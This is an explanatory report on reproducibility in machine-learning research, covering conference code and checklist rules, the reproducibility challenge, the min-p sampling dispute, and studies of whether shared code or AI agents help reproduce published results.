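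New datasets must come with a Croissant file, a description in a standard format that software can read. NeurIPS runs automated checks on these files and has desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid one. Reviewers receive a report on whether the links work and the description is complete. They must judge for themselves what software cannot check, such as whether the authors have been frank about biases in the data.

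Data and code in this track are due on the same day as the paper. Authors can keep a dataset private during review, but NeurIPS (2026) requires them to make it public by the camera-ready deadline, or the paper may be removed from the conference and its proceedings. They may restrict access permanently only in exceptional cases, such as sensitive medical records, and must then grant access through an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, works quickly and will last for many years. A benchmark may include a secret test set, to keep the answers out of future models' training data, as long as its main contribution is public.

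The difference between the tracks makes sense. Researchers can learn from a paper about a new training method even if they have to rebuild it, whereas a benchmark nobody can obtain is almost useless. Enforcement is also easier for datasets because software can test whether they download. No comparable test exists for whether a paper describes its experiments fully enough.

#### Conferences that mostly encourage

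ICML has barely changed its position on code sharing since 2019, when it "highly" encouraged authors to submit code. Its 2026 author instructions drop the word "highly" but repeat the 2019 sentence that reviewers will take reproducibility and the availability of code into account. Reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary files. For accepted papers, ICML publishes the supplementary material from the original submission on OpenReview. It accepts no supplement with the camera-ready version, so authors who improve their code after submission have to archive the new version elsewhere.

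For papers due in September 2026, ICLR similarly encourages authors to share code and recommends a paragraph on reproducibility, pointing to the parts of the paper, appendix and supplementary files that would help somebody repeat the work. The paragraph is optional, as it was the year before, and does not count towards the page limit. Authors must include a statement on their use of AI. Because reviewing at ICLR is public, an outsider who tries the code and finds a problem can post a comment under their own name before the decision.

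AAAI, a broad conference on artificial intelligence, has more demanding written rules. For its 2027 meeting, with papers due in July 2026, it requires a reproducibility checklist and tells reviewers to consider reproducibility in their decision. Reviewers must also disregard any promise to release materials after publication and assume that anything missing from the submission will never be released. This closes the gap NeurIPS left in 2019 by waiting until the camera-ready stage.

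The checklist for the previous AAAI meeting, which AAAI (2025) published in full, covers experiments in more detail than the NeurIPS checklist. Authors state how many values they tried for each hyperparameter, how they set random seeds, how many runs each result is based on, and whether they used a suitable statistical test. They can answer "partial" to many items, which is probably more honest than a forced choice. They also state whether they will release their code on publication, though AAAI now tells reviewers to ignore such promises.

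AAAI's instructions for the 2027 meeting also conflict. Reviewers are supposed to assess reproducibility from everything in the submission, yet AAAI (2026) makes the code and data package optional and says that reviewers need not consult the supplementary material. Conscientious reviewers will open the package anyway, but those short of time are allowed to skip it.

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its checklist draws largely on the one that NeurIPS used in 2021. For every "yes", authors give the section of the paper that contains the information, so reviewers can check the answer quickly. For every "no", they give a reason. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if their authors systematically leave out these section references and reasons, but it does not treat a justified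 "no" as grounds for rejection.

The form covers reporting in some depth. For instance, authors state whether a score is an average, the best of several runs or a single run, and they estimate the computing power used for all experiments, including those that did not lead to the final results. But none of the questions is about whether they have released their code, so a paper can satisfy the whole checklist and still leave a second team to write all the code from scratch.

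| Venue | Required | Only asked | Who checks | After a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Checklist; some way to reproduce or verify the results | Code and data | Reviewers, who need not open the code | Handbook names no specific penalty |
| NeurIPS, Evaluations and Datasets | Code for reusable programs; accessible new datasets with a Croissant file | Code for analytical papers, with a written reason if it is missing | Software, then reviewers | Possible desk rejection for placeholder descriptions |
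| ICML | No code, data or checklist in the author instructions | Code | Reviewers, if they choose | No checklist answers to falsify |
| ICLR | Statement on AI use | Code; reproducibility paragraph | Reviewers, if they choose; public commenters | Guidelines name no specific penalty for the paragraph |
| AAAI | Checklist | Code and data package | Reviewers, who need not open the package | Instructions name no specific penalty |
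| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist with section numbers or reasons | The reporting details themselves | Reviewers | Possible desk rejection |

#### What happens when an answer is wrong

None of these rules requires anyone to rerun a paper's experiments before acceptance. Reviewers are volunteers with several papers each, and running a stranger's code can take days. It can also be dangerous, so NeurIPS warns reviewers that it does not check submitted code for security problems and advises them to run it only in an isolated environment. Conferences therefore depend heavily on authors' honesty, and also on their care, because a hurried student can easily tick the wrong box by mistake.

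Most of the organisers say little about the penalty for a false answer. ACL Rolling Review gives the clearest warning in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), which says that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. ICLR's threat to desk-reject papers over incorrect information applies to authors' OpenReview profiles, which it uses to decide who has to review. AAAI can reject papers for breaches of its general ethics rules, which would presumably cover a deliberate lie on the checklist.

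Publishing the answers may be more effective than these threats. NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper, and ACL Rolling Review began doing the same with the EMNLP conference in 2025. Anyone who tries to repeat the work can then compare the authors' answers with the paper and the repository. Desk rejection is no longer possible by that stage, but NeurIPS can still investigate misconduct and revoke a paper's published status for breaches of its ethics code. It does not say whether a false "yes" about error bars or code would be serious enough.

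## Who repeats published experiments, and what comes of it?

The conference rules don't require anyone to rerun experiments, so volunteers, many of them students, do this work. Their main outlet is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau launched at ICLR in 2018. The 2019 challenge at NeurIPS was its third round.

### From class project to conference track

The organisers chose ICLR partly because its schedule suited graduate courses that needed a final project. Its public review process also let students pick a paper and ask its authors questions. Pineau and colleagues give figures for the first three rounds, in which teams claimed a paper before trying to repeat its experiments.

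| Round | Submissions to the conference | Papers claimed | Institutions taking part | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 981 | 123 | 31 | Not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,591 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

The 173 papers in the third round were about an eighth of the papers NeurIPS accepted that year, and at most half of them got a reviewed report. The round opened four days after the camera-ready deadline, so teams could use any code the authors had published. NeurIPS reviewers then picked a few of the best reports for ReScience C, an open journal for reproductions in all computational sciences.

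The organisers have since tried to make reproducing papers more rewarding. As they explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, reproductions propose no new architecture and beat no record, so the field's usual standard of novelty counts against them. In 2023 the organisers moved MLRC from ReScience C to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a better-known journal with open reviews. MLRC held its own conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official track of NeurIPS in 2026.

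Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a paper can enter the new track only after TMLR has accepted it. The MLRC committee then checks little more than whether it fits the programme. The papers are published in TMLR, not in the NeurIPS proceedings. Even for this track, NeurIPS "strongly" recommends that authors share their code but does not require it.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, with talks and posters scheduled for 10 December in Sydney. The Best Paper Award went to Pascal Iversen and colleagues, who used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. Four of the other papers form two pairs. The papers in each pair test the same original, so readers can compare two attempts, although the papers in one pair share an author.

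The move to TMLR also raised the standard for acceptance. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* does not require a method to be novel, but it allows reviewers to reject a class report that reruns a paper's experiments and draws no wider lesson. MLRC began with that kind of class project. The stricter standard probably gives readers better papers, but it also makes it harder to publish a plain confirmation, which would often help a reader decide whether to build on a result.

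### Why there is no pass or fail

The organisers refuse to sort papers into reproducible and irreproducible ones. Pineau and colleagues say that few reports lead to such a simple answer, and that a score would also be too coarse. A paper usually makes several claims, and each can hold under some conditions and fail under others.

Suppose a team reruns the original code from the moth paper and finds that the new crops beat the old ones by two percentage points, as published. When the team writes its own code, the gain shrinks to half a point. On photographs of beetles, the new crops do slightly worse than the old ones. Someone who studies beetles needs the third result, and would be misled if told only that the paper's result had been reproduced, based on the first.

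However, the MLRC reports can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole field. A site at Delft University of Technology does try to count successes and failures. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a course in which groups of two to four students spent eight weeks, at about 13 hours a week each, repeating part of a paper. The site held 57 reproductions of 24 papers, of which around 40% of the reproductions succeeded and around 40% failed. These figures are weak evidence about machine learning in general, because the students judged their own success, staff had looked for papers with available data and modest computing needs, and some failures may have been the students' own mistakes.

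### The min-p case

One of the 16 papers for 2026 re-examines a popular way of generating text. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a sampler picks one. Basic sampling can pick any token, so it occasionally picks something absurd. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, makes the text more varied but also makes absurd choices more likely. A common safeguard, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to reach a chosen share of the total probability, such as 90%.

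Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a different cut-off, called min-p. The sampler takes the probability of the likeliest token, p_max, and multiplies it by a fixed fraction, p_base. It keeps a token v only if

P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max

and then draws from the tokens that remain, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the five likeliest tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 90% keeps the first three. Min-p with p_base = 0.1 sets the cut-off at 8% and keeps only the first. If the likeliest token had a probability of just 10%, the cut-off would drop to 1% and many more tokens could survive. The model therefore gets little freedom when it is confident and more when it is unsure.

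Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their evidence was benchmark scores, ratings by human readers, ratings by another language model, and adoption by programmers. The paper received the 18th highest score of all submissions to ICLR 2025 and was selected for an oral presentation, as were roughly the top 1% of submissions.

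Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined all four in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that a fellow Stanford student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p, and had come to think he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show. The critics worked mostly from the human readers' scores and written comments that the original team had released, along with its notebook of commands for the benchmark tests. The results of the language-model ratings appeared in a separate repository while the critics were writing.

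#### What the critics found

A third of the scores in the file of human ratings were for basic sampling, and the original paper had left them out without saying so. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that min-p "consistently" beat top-p in all settings, but their statistical test pooled every setting, so it tested only whether min-p was better on average. The pool included top-p with p = 0.1, which leaves the model almost no choice of words and scored as low as 1.83 out of 10 for diversity.

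The critics left out those settings and compared min-p separately with basic sampling and top-p, testing quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% threshold. Running many tests can produce significant results by luck, so the critics also divided the threshold by 12, a standard correction, and only one result remained significant.

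This refutes the claim that min-p "consistently" did better, but it does not show that the samplers are equally good. In the settings the critics analysed, min-p had the highest average ratings for both quality and diversity at all three temperatures, although it led the runner-up by only 0.06 to 0.46 points on a ten-point scale. All the readers rated the same three stories for each setting, so one unusually good story could account for a small lead. The ratings are better described as inconclusive than as evidence against min-p.

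To test the benchmark claim, the critics ran experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using about 6,000 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time. They tested nine models, each in two versions, with four samplers and 31 temperatures. A sampler tried with more settings tends to show a higher best score, so they compared the best results from equal numbers of attempts. The samplers performed about the same for 15 of the 18 versions, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues then pointed out that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, which the critics had copied from Nguyen and colleagues' own notebook. The critics reran everything with the standard format, and min-p did better for two versions.

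The two sides were partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that one model at a temperature of 1.5 solved 18.42% of the problems with min-p and 0.68% with top-p. The same model solved 39.35% at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the most likely token and the choice of sampler makes no difference. Min-p protects against high temperatures on this test, but anyone who wants correct answers can turn the temperature down. High temperatures make more sense for fiction, where the evidence came from ratings.

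In the ratings by a language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. The original paper reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). This selection favoured min-p, but the margin of error was about 3.7 points, so none of these numbers separates the two methods. Nguyen and colleagues' best result was a win rate of 56.54% at a temperature of 1.5, but their appendix lists a run with the same settings and another random seed that won only 52.86%.

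The fourth claim was that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The critics counted 453,000 stars across eight leading language-model projects combined. The min-p team had searched GitHub for the name, which turned up many unrelated files. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, had praised the reported adoption, apparently without checking it.

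#### How the authors replied

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the adoption figures, explained the faulty search, and thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for "constructive discussions". They added the missing ratings to their table. A later version also reports top-p's higher win rate and replaces "consistently scored higher" with a milder statement about advantages at high temperatures. They kept their main claim and still conclude that min-p consistently outperforms other methods. They defend comparisons at a fixed temperature by arguing that users commonly choose one, and they cite outside evaluations that broadly agree with theirs.

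They also ran a second human study with new settings and longer stories, which they say "reinforced" their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same data, because min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. They acknowledge that the original data "weakly" suggest a benefit at high temperatures, and that new evidence could change their conclusions.

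The case shows the value of sharing data, because without the ratings file nobody outside the team would have known about the missing baseline. But the file was already public while the paper was receiving honours, and the omission came to light only when an outsider with a stalled project read the file.

Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, gives the critics' account of what happened next. Conferences rejected the critique several times. At ICML 2026, a reviewer referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct", and several reviewers suggested sending it to MLRC instead. Schaeffer calls the adoption figures "fabricated", but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a careless search explains them just as well. TMLR eventually accepted the critique, and MLRC gave it an Outstanding Paper Award.

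Meanwhile, other researchers had built on min-p. One team, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, used it to test whether a sampler designed for diversity would make models' answers less alike. Min-p barely helped, and the team concluded that the problem had to be fixed in training. Schaeffer objects that this conclusion follows only if min-p increases diversity. He is right that the experiment leaves better samplers untested.

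### Artefact evaluation and badges

MLRC volunteers usually start after a conference has published a paper. Many computer-systems conferences run artefact evaluation, in which a committee tries the authors' code between acceptance and publication. Participation is normally voluntary. The authors submit their code and data with instructions, and evaluators, often doctoral students, install and run the code. If something breaks, the evaluators can usually ask the authors for a fix. The outcome does not affect acceptance, but a successful paper carries badges on its first page.

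The ACM's "Artifacts Available" badge means that a paper's materials are in a permanent public archive, even if nobody has run them. "Artifacts Evaluated" has two levels. "Functional" means the materials are documented, complete and working, and "Reusable" means they are good enough for others to build on. The two "Results" badges require another team to obtain the main results. In the few weeks available, a committee can often rerun the submitted code but can rarely write its own.

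MLSys, a conference on the software and hardware behind machine learning, runs a similar evaluation. The largest machine-learning conferences have been slower to adopt the practice, mainly because it takes so much work. Yildiz and colleagues cite the 2020 evaluation at ASPLOS, a much smaller systems conference, as an example of "colossal amounts of manual effort". NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019. Having two evaluators spend two days each on every paper would have taken about 5,700 working days, and the conference has since grown about fourfold.

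Computing power is another obstacle. Pineau and colleagues answer the objection that some experiments are too large to repeat by saying that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. But those systems were famous, and people badly wanted to copy them. A volunteer with little computing power would find it harder to repeat the experiments in an obscure paper.

These are good arguments against evaluating every paper, but they are weaker against a voluntary scheme. Evaluators could take a few hundred papers and check only the parts that take little time, such as the accuracy of a network that the authors have already trained. Authors may have little reason to volunteer, though, since an accepted paper counts on a CV with or without a badge. Pineau and colleagues list badges among the incentives that should be tested for the reproducibility challenge itself.

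### A track for refutations

Fifteen researchers, including the three min-p critics and David Donoho, argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) that conferences should publish criticism in a separate track. They include the min-p critique as a sample submission.

A journal has permanent editors who can attach a correction to an article or retract it, but a machine-learning conference mostly leaves corrections to the authors. Critics can post on social media or comment on OpenReview, but few readers see the comments and no independent expert checks them. One researcher found that a much-discussed new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field would not value one.

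Submissions would have to be correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticised paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original. The group chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. For example, several papers warned that language models would collapse if they learned from earlier models' output. The group accepts that this follows from the papers' assumptions, but in those papers each new model learned only from its predecessor's text. When other researchers mixed in real data, the models hardly got worse.

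The group also acknowledges that the proposed track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and that critics make mistakes too. One team announced that it had broken a defence against deliberately misleading inputs, then had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments. Some people also think the track is unnecessary, because conferences already publish important critiques and have given at least one an award. The group replies that critiques are harder to get through review, particularly when a reviewer doesn't care about the original work or has ties to it.

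Another problem is that a track for refutations would reward people for refuting. A team that spent months on a famous paper and found it sound would have nothing to submit, and a team with an ambiguous result would be tempted to call it a failure. MLRC avoids this by inviting both confirmations and failures. Its new place at NeurIPS also gives critics some of the visibility the proposal asks for, but the call for papers includes no procedure for linking a critique to the original paper or correcting that paper.

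### Who gains from checking

Yildiz and colleagues surveyed 43 students from the Delft course and 101 other people in AI. The researchers among them valued reproductions highly, but more of them wanted others to reproduce their work than were willing to contribute reproductions. They were also more doubtful than the students that the community values such work. The sample was small, and people who dislike reproductions probably ignored the invitation.

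Students are an exception, because a course gives them credit whatever they find. Pineau and colleagues saw the highest participation in 2019 at universities such as McGill and KTH, in several cases because a professor had made the challenge a final project. The University of Amsterdam has built a course around the challenge. The work is good training, and most of the Delft students said they had learned something about how science works. But it also means that the field's least experienced members do much of its checking, and only on papers whose experiments can be repeated within a term and on a small computing budget.

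They are also in a weak position to insist that a well-known laboratory is wrong. Pineau and colleagues observe that publishing a new positive finding takes much less evidence than publishing a refutation of an old one. Schaeffer writes that he began his career by failing to reproduce work from *Nature* and NeurIPS, and that people accused him of incompetence and laziness. After he published a refutation in 2022, more than a dozen researchers told him privately that they had failed to reproduce the same work.

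## Does sharing code and data make results easier to reproduce?

Teams that have the original code and data are usually better at reproducing results than teams without them. It is hard to say how much better, because authors who share their materials may differ from other authors in ways that also affect reproducibility, and because researchers define success very differently.

### Twenty-two highly cited papers

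In machine learning, the most direct comparison comes from Gundersen and colleagues, who spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited papers. They found both code and data for seven, and only data for the other 15. They did not contact the papers' authors because they thought the published material should be enough.

The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, and most of the papers contained several. An experiment matched if its outcome was identical to the published one or supported the same conclusion. A paper was a success if every experiment the team completed matched, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If the team could not complete any of a paper's experiments, it recorded no result for that paper.

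| Materials available | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Reproduced at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The totals above come from applying the team's definitions to its own experiment counts. Several papers have different labels in the published list.

The gap is large, but only seven of the papers had code. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 49% to 97% with code and from 15% to 58% without it (own calculation, Wilson method). If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time (own calculation, two-sided Fisher test), just above the usual 5% threshold. Other researchers have since used the two rates to make an estimate for the whole field, but 22 papers are too few to support one.

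The definition of success is also lenient, because it leaves out experiments the team never got to. One of the five full successes with code is based on a single experiment out of ten. One of the partial successes without code is based on one match among eight completed experiments, out of 68 in the paper. The team completed every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, and none of those three had shared code.

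Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the result. With code, 20 of 45 completed experiments matched (44%), compared with 41 of 74 without it (55%), as calculated here from the published percentages. But two papers dominate these totals. One accounts for 24 of the 25 mismatches with code, and the other for 34 of the 41 matches without code. Excluding these two papers, 20 of 21 experiments matched with code and 7 of 28 without it. Counting papers is therefore the better method here, but it is uncomfortable that so much depends on individual cases.

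Sharing code probably helped partly by making the work faster. Time ran out on ten of the 15 papers without code and on two of the seven with it. Ten of the papers without code ended in failure or no result, and time had run out on seven of those. A team with 200 hours might have reproduced some of those seven.

The gap also depends on what counts as shared code. Two papers came with compiled programs, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read to check what they do. Gundersen and colleagues therefore treated them as papers without code, which is defensible, and failed to reproduce either. If the two were counted as papers with code, the rates would be 6 of 9 with code and 5 of 13 without, a much smaller gap.

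#### Does the documentation of the code matter?

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 69 problems of 20 types and checked which types were associated with failed reproductions. Every attempt failed when the online dataset did not match the paper's or the authors had not described how they split the data. Problems with the code seemed less harmful. The team at least partly reproduced every paper with missing random seeds or an unclear code version. It also reproduced four of the five papers that came with code for the method but not for the experiments. The researchers conclude that authors need to document their data carefully, but that almost any code will do if people can read it.

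The advice on data is sensible, because even a perfect copy of the moth researchers' program will not produce the same 40-photograph difference if it runs on other photographs. The finding on code is much weaker. Authors can document their code badly only if they have released some, and the team reproduced six of the seven papers with readable code, so almost any flaw in released code would have looked harmless. The team also recorded poor code documentation only once. A reader who took the figures on random seeds literally would even conclude that authors should leave the seeds out.

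The team also fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the 20 types of problem, and it classified 91% of the papers correctly. That accuracy means little because there were almost as many types of problem as papers, and there were no other papers to test the model on.

### Why other success rates differ so much

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports a much higher rate without using any of the authors' code. Over six years he tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code. He would accept a smaller speed gain than claimed if it was still large, such as 300 times faster where the authors had claimed 700.

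Raff's success rate was nearly twice the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues achieved without code, but the two tasks were very different. Raff chose papers that interested him, often because he wanted to add their methods to his own software library. Many described well-known algorithms for which lecture notes were available. He could write to the authors, he learned more about the subject as he went, and he could set a paper aside and return to it later.

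A follow-up paper, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020), reports how long 90 of the successful attempts took. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8. The longest attempt in the original study took four and a half years. These are calendar days, and Raff worked on the papers on and off, so nobody can convert them into hours of effort. But they support his argument that the useful question is how long a paper takes to reproduce, and that a failure often means only that somebody stopped trying. Many of the failures under the 40-hour limit fit that description.

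#### Do careful authors explain the benefit of code?

Authors who publish code may also write clearer papers or do sounder work, which would make their papers easier to reproduce even if the code itself were useless. Raff's data offer a rough test of this. He never looked at a paper's code before he had reproduced the paper, so any advantage for papers with published code would have to come from something else.

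Raff tried to reproduce papers without looking at their code and found no significant relationship between published code and success (p = 0.213). This weakly supports the view that sharing code helps because people can use the code, not because careful authors are more likely to share it. But careful authors could still account for some of the benefit, since the follow-up estimated that he reproduced papers with published code at about 1.5 times the rate of others, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.8 to 2.8 times (own calculation). Raff also excluded any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding. If he was more likely to look when he was stuck, this removed some of the hardest papers with code.

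His success was related to how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the whole program, and he reproduced every paper that he had to read only once. This link is partly circular, since people reread papers that they are struggling with. He also reproduced papers more often when they specified their hyperparameters, whereas Gundersen and colleagues found no such link in their smaller sample. A list of settings is more useful to somebody who must write a program from scratch than to somebody who can find the settings in the code.

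#### What a reply from the authors is worth

Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Getting a reply predicted success better than any other feature he recorded.

When Raff contacted authors about 50 papers, he reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. The difference is so large that the answers themselves very likely helped, although authors who reply may also be the ones who remember their work and kept good records of it, and Raff suggests that a reply may simply have encouraged him to keep trying. The answers supplied details that the papers lacked, which published code can also do without anyone having to wait for a reply. Gundersen and colleagues describe Raff's success rate as rising from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors, but the 84%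 covers only the papers whose authors replied. For all 50, the rate was 46%, lower than the 68% for the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact (own calculations), probably because he wrote mostly when he was in difficulty.

#### Code that builds and code that gives the right answer

*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016) describes how Collberg and Proebsting became interested in repeatability when they tried to check a paper on computer security. That paper's authors did not send their code. When Collberg and Proebsting tried to write their own, they found that the paper used an undefined variable and contained a formula that was wrong as written. They gave up after the authors' university, which could not find the code, asked for $2,263.66 to search for and release the authors' emails.

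They then looked for the code behind 601 papers on computer systems, most of them from 2012, and emailed the authors if they could not find it. They tested whether they could build the code, meaning turn it into a working program. They obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes for 32.3% of papers. This rose to 48.3% when an assistant had unlimited time, and to 54.0% when they included code that they had failed to build but its authors believed would build with reasonable effort. These percentages exclude papers that needed unusual hardware or had no code behind their results, and some whose authors the pair had already emailed about another paper.

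Collberg and Proebsting did not check whether any of the programs gave the published results, so Gundersen and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite the 32% as the share of papers that the pair repeated by running the experiments. The rise from 32.3% to 48.3% shows how much a time limit alone can change a rate.

Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tried to reproduce the published results of eight language-processing papers using their public code and data. According to Gundersen and colleagues, they succeeded with only two (25%). With so few papers, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 59% (own calculation). The result is at least a reason not to treat the 86% as what people can normally expect from public code.

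| Study | What the second team used | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues | Code and data, up to 40 hours | At least one completed experiment supports the published conclusion | 86% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Data without code, up to 40 hours | The same | 33% |
| Raff | The paper and sometimes its authors' help, but never their code | New code confirms at least 75% of the claims | 63.5% |
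| Collberg and Proebsting | Code, from the web or the authors | The code builds | 32.3% to 54.0% |
| Arvan and colleagues | Code and data | The published results come out again | 25% |

These rates are based on different papers, time limits and definitions of success, so the difference between two of them does not measure the benefit of sharing code. Measuring that benefit requires a study that varies only the materials and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

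### Giving the code to half the teams at random

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, came closest to testing whether sharing code makes results easier to reproduce, though in social science. They asked 85 teams of one to three researchers, all starting from the same data, to reproduce a 2014 analysis of whether immigration weakens public support for social policy, and randomly chose which teams would get the code. One group received the article, its technical appendix and the original program. The other received only a description of the methods, including whether the effects were positive or negative and whether they were statistically significant.

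With the code, 95.7% of the teams' results had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance threshold, compared with 89.3% without it. The difference was much larger for exact figures. With the code, 76.9% of results came within 1% of the published number, compared with 48.1% without it. Among teams with the code, 61.5% matched at least 95% of the figures this closely, compared with 6.5% of teams without it (three of 46).

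Most of these teams wrote their own code rather than only rerunning the original. That code was in Stata, a statistics package, and the organisers asked Stata users in the first group to write their own version based on it. Other teams worked in whatever software they knew. The teams therefore used the original code largely as a very precise description of the method.

For example, the survey had a category for people who were helping a family member. The original authors counted them as part-time workers, but some teams counted them as unemployed and others put them outside the labour force. Either choice is reasonable for a team that hasn't been told how the original authors classified them. Breznau and colleagues found that the program contained details that a team needed for an exact match but could not find in the paper or its supplement.

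Teams were randomly assigned and all worked from the same original paper, so differences between authors can't affect the comparison. But the teams without the code also lacked the published numbers, so they couldn't use them to notice mistakes and would submit any wrong figure in good faith. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of having the code and the numbers, and the effect of the code alone is unknown.

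Teams also dropped out unevenly. The organisers assigned 50 teams to the group with the code and 49 to the other, but 11 left the first and only three left the second. If the weakest teams left, the first group would look better than it should. Suppose every team that left would have failed completely. Exact matching would still favour the teams with the code, by 48% to 6%, but agreement on sign and significance would fall to about 75% with the code and 84% without it, which reverses the result (own calculations). That is an extreme assumption, but the evidence that code helps teams reproduce exact numbers is clearly stronger than the evidence that it helps them reproduce broad conclusions.

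It is also unclear how well these figures transfer to machine learning. The teams ran standard statistical models on a fixed survey, where the same program should give the same answer every time. Someone retraining a neural network without the original code has many more settings to guess, and the result changes with each random seed. Sharing code might therefore help more in machine learning by reducing the guesswork, but even an exact copy of the program may not reproduce the reported number.

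### AI agents with fewer and fewer artefacts

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce results from machine-learning papers. The agents were language models that could read files and write and run programs. The researchers chose one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Before any agent started, they set how close it had to come to that result and how much processor time it could use. A separate language model then graded each attempt from the logs and output files, without relying on the agent's own account.

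The researchers grouped the papers by what their authors had released. For 34 papers, the agents had the code, the data and the trained model. For another 33, they had to train the model themselves. For the last 33, the data were public but the code was not, so the agents had to write the program from the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four agents overall, reproduced 41% of the papers in the first group, 27% in the second and 12% in the third.

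Only DeepSeek's success rate fell steadily with every missing artefact. For the other three agents, the first two groups were within nine percentage points of each other. DeepSeek's drop between these groups, from 41% (14 papers) to 27% (9 papers), could easily be chance. The difference between papers with and without code is clearer. All four agents did worst without code, and together they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts (10%), compared with 60 of 268 when they had it (22%, own calculation). Having the trained model as well as the code made little measurable difference.

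As with the 22 highly cited papers, the original authors chose what to release. A laboratory that keeps its code private may work on more complicated systems or describe them less fully. The researchers balanced the sample by how much computing each result needed, but could not balance it by difficulty.

The agents may also have had an unfair advantage on papers with code. The agents were all released after the papers, so Salunkhe and colleagues warn that they may have been trained on the published code. That would make code look more useful than it is. Each agent had only one attempt at each paper, and no human tried the same tasks. In 76 attempts the agent followed the right procedure but still missed the target, and nobody knows whether the cause was the agent, an unlucky random seed or the original paper.

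The low rates are weak evidence of what AI can do, because the researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. The best agent's failure on 59% of the papers for which it had everything is more interesting. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, so lack of computing power was rarely the reason. Finding the right thing to run was a more common problem. In 18 of the 136 attempts in this group, the agent measured the wrong released artefact, such as another version of the trained model. For seven papers, a released model description or configuration file gave a setting that contradicted the paper, so even users of a complete release may not know which setting is right.

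### The same papers with a better release

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, kept the papers the same and improved the releases. They used 36 papers from ICML 2026 that had public code. The language model Opus 5 worked through each one and produced an improved release with four parts:

- a repaired version of the code
- an installation procedure that works
- scripts that start each experiment and collect its result
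- a guide that explains the settings, the corrections and any conflicts between paper and code

Other agents then tried to reproduce 1,029 measurements, using either the original release or the improved one. They had no access to the conversations in which Opus 5 had built the improved version. An attempt succeeded if its result was close enough to those of five human reproducers and an automated auditor found no sign that the agent had copied or invented the number.

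The average success rate across four models rose from 76.4% with the original releases to 92.6% with the improved ones. The model that did worst with the original releases gained 23.2 percentage points, while Opus 5, which did best with them, gained 5.5. Skilled users can evidently work out much of what is missing from a poor release, so better documentation helps less skilled users most. In a separate test on 45 studies from computer science, medicine and social science, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 73.3%.

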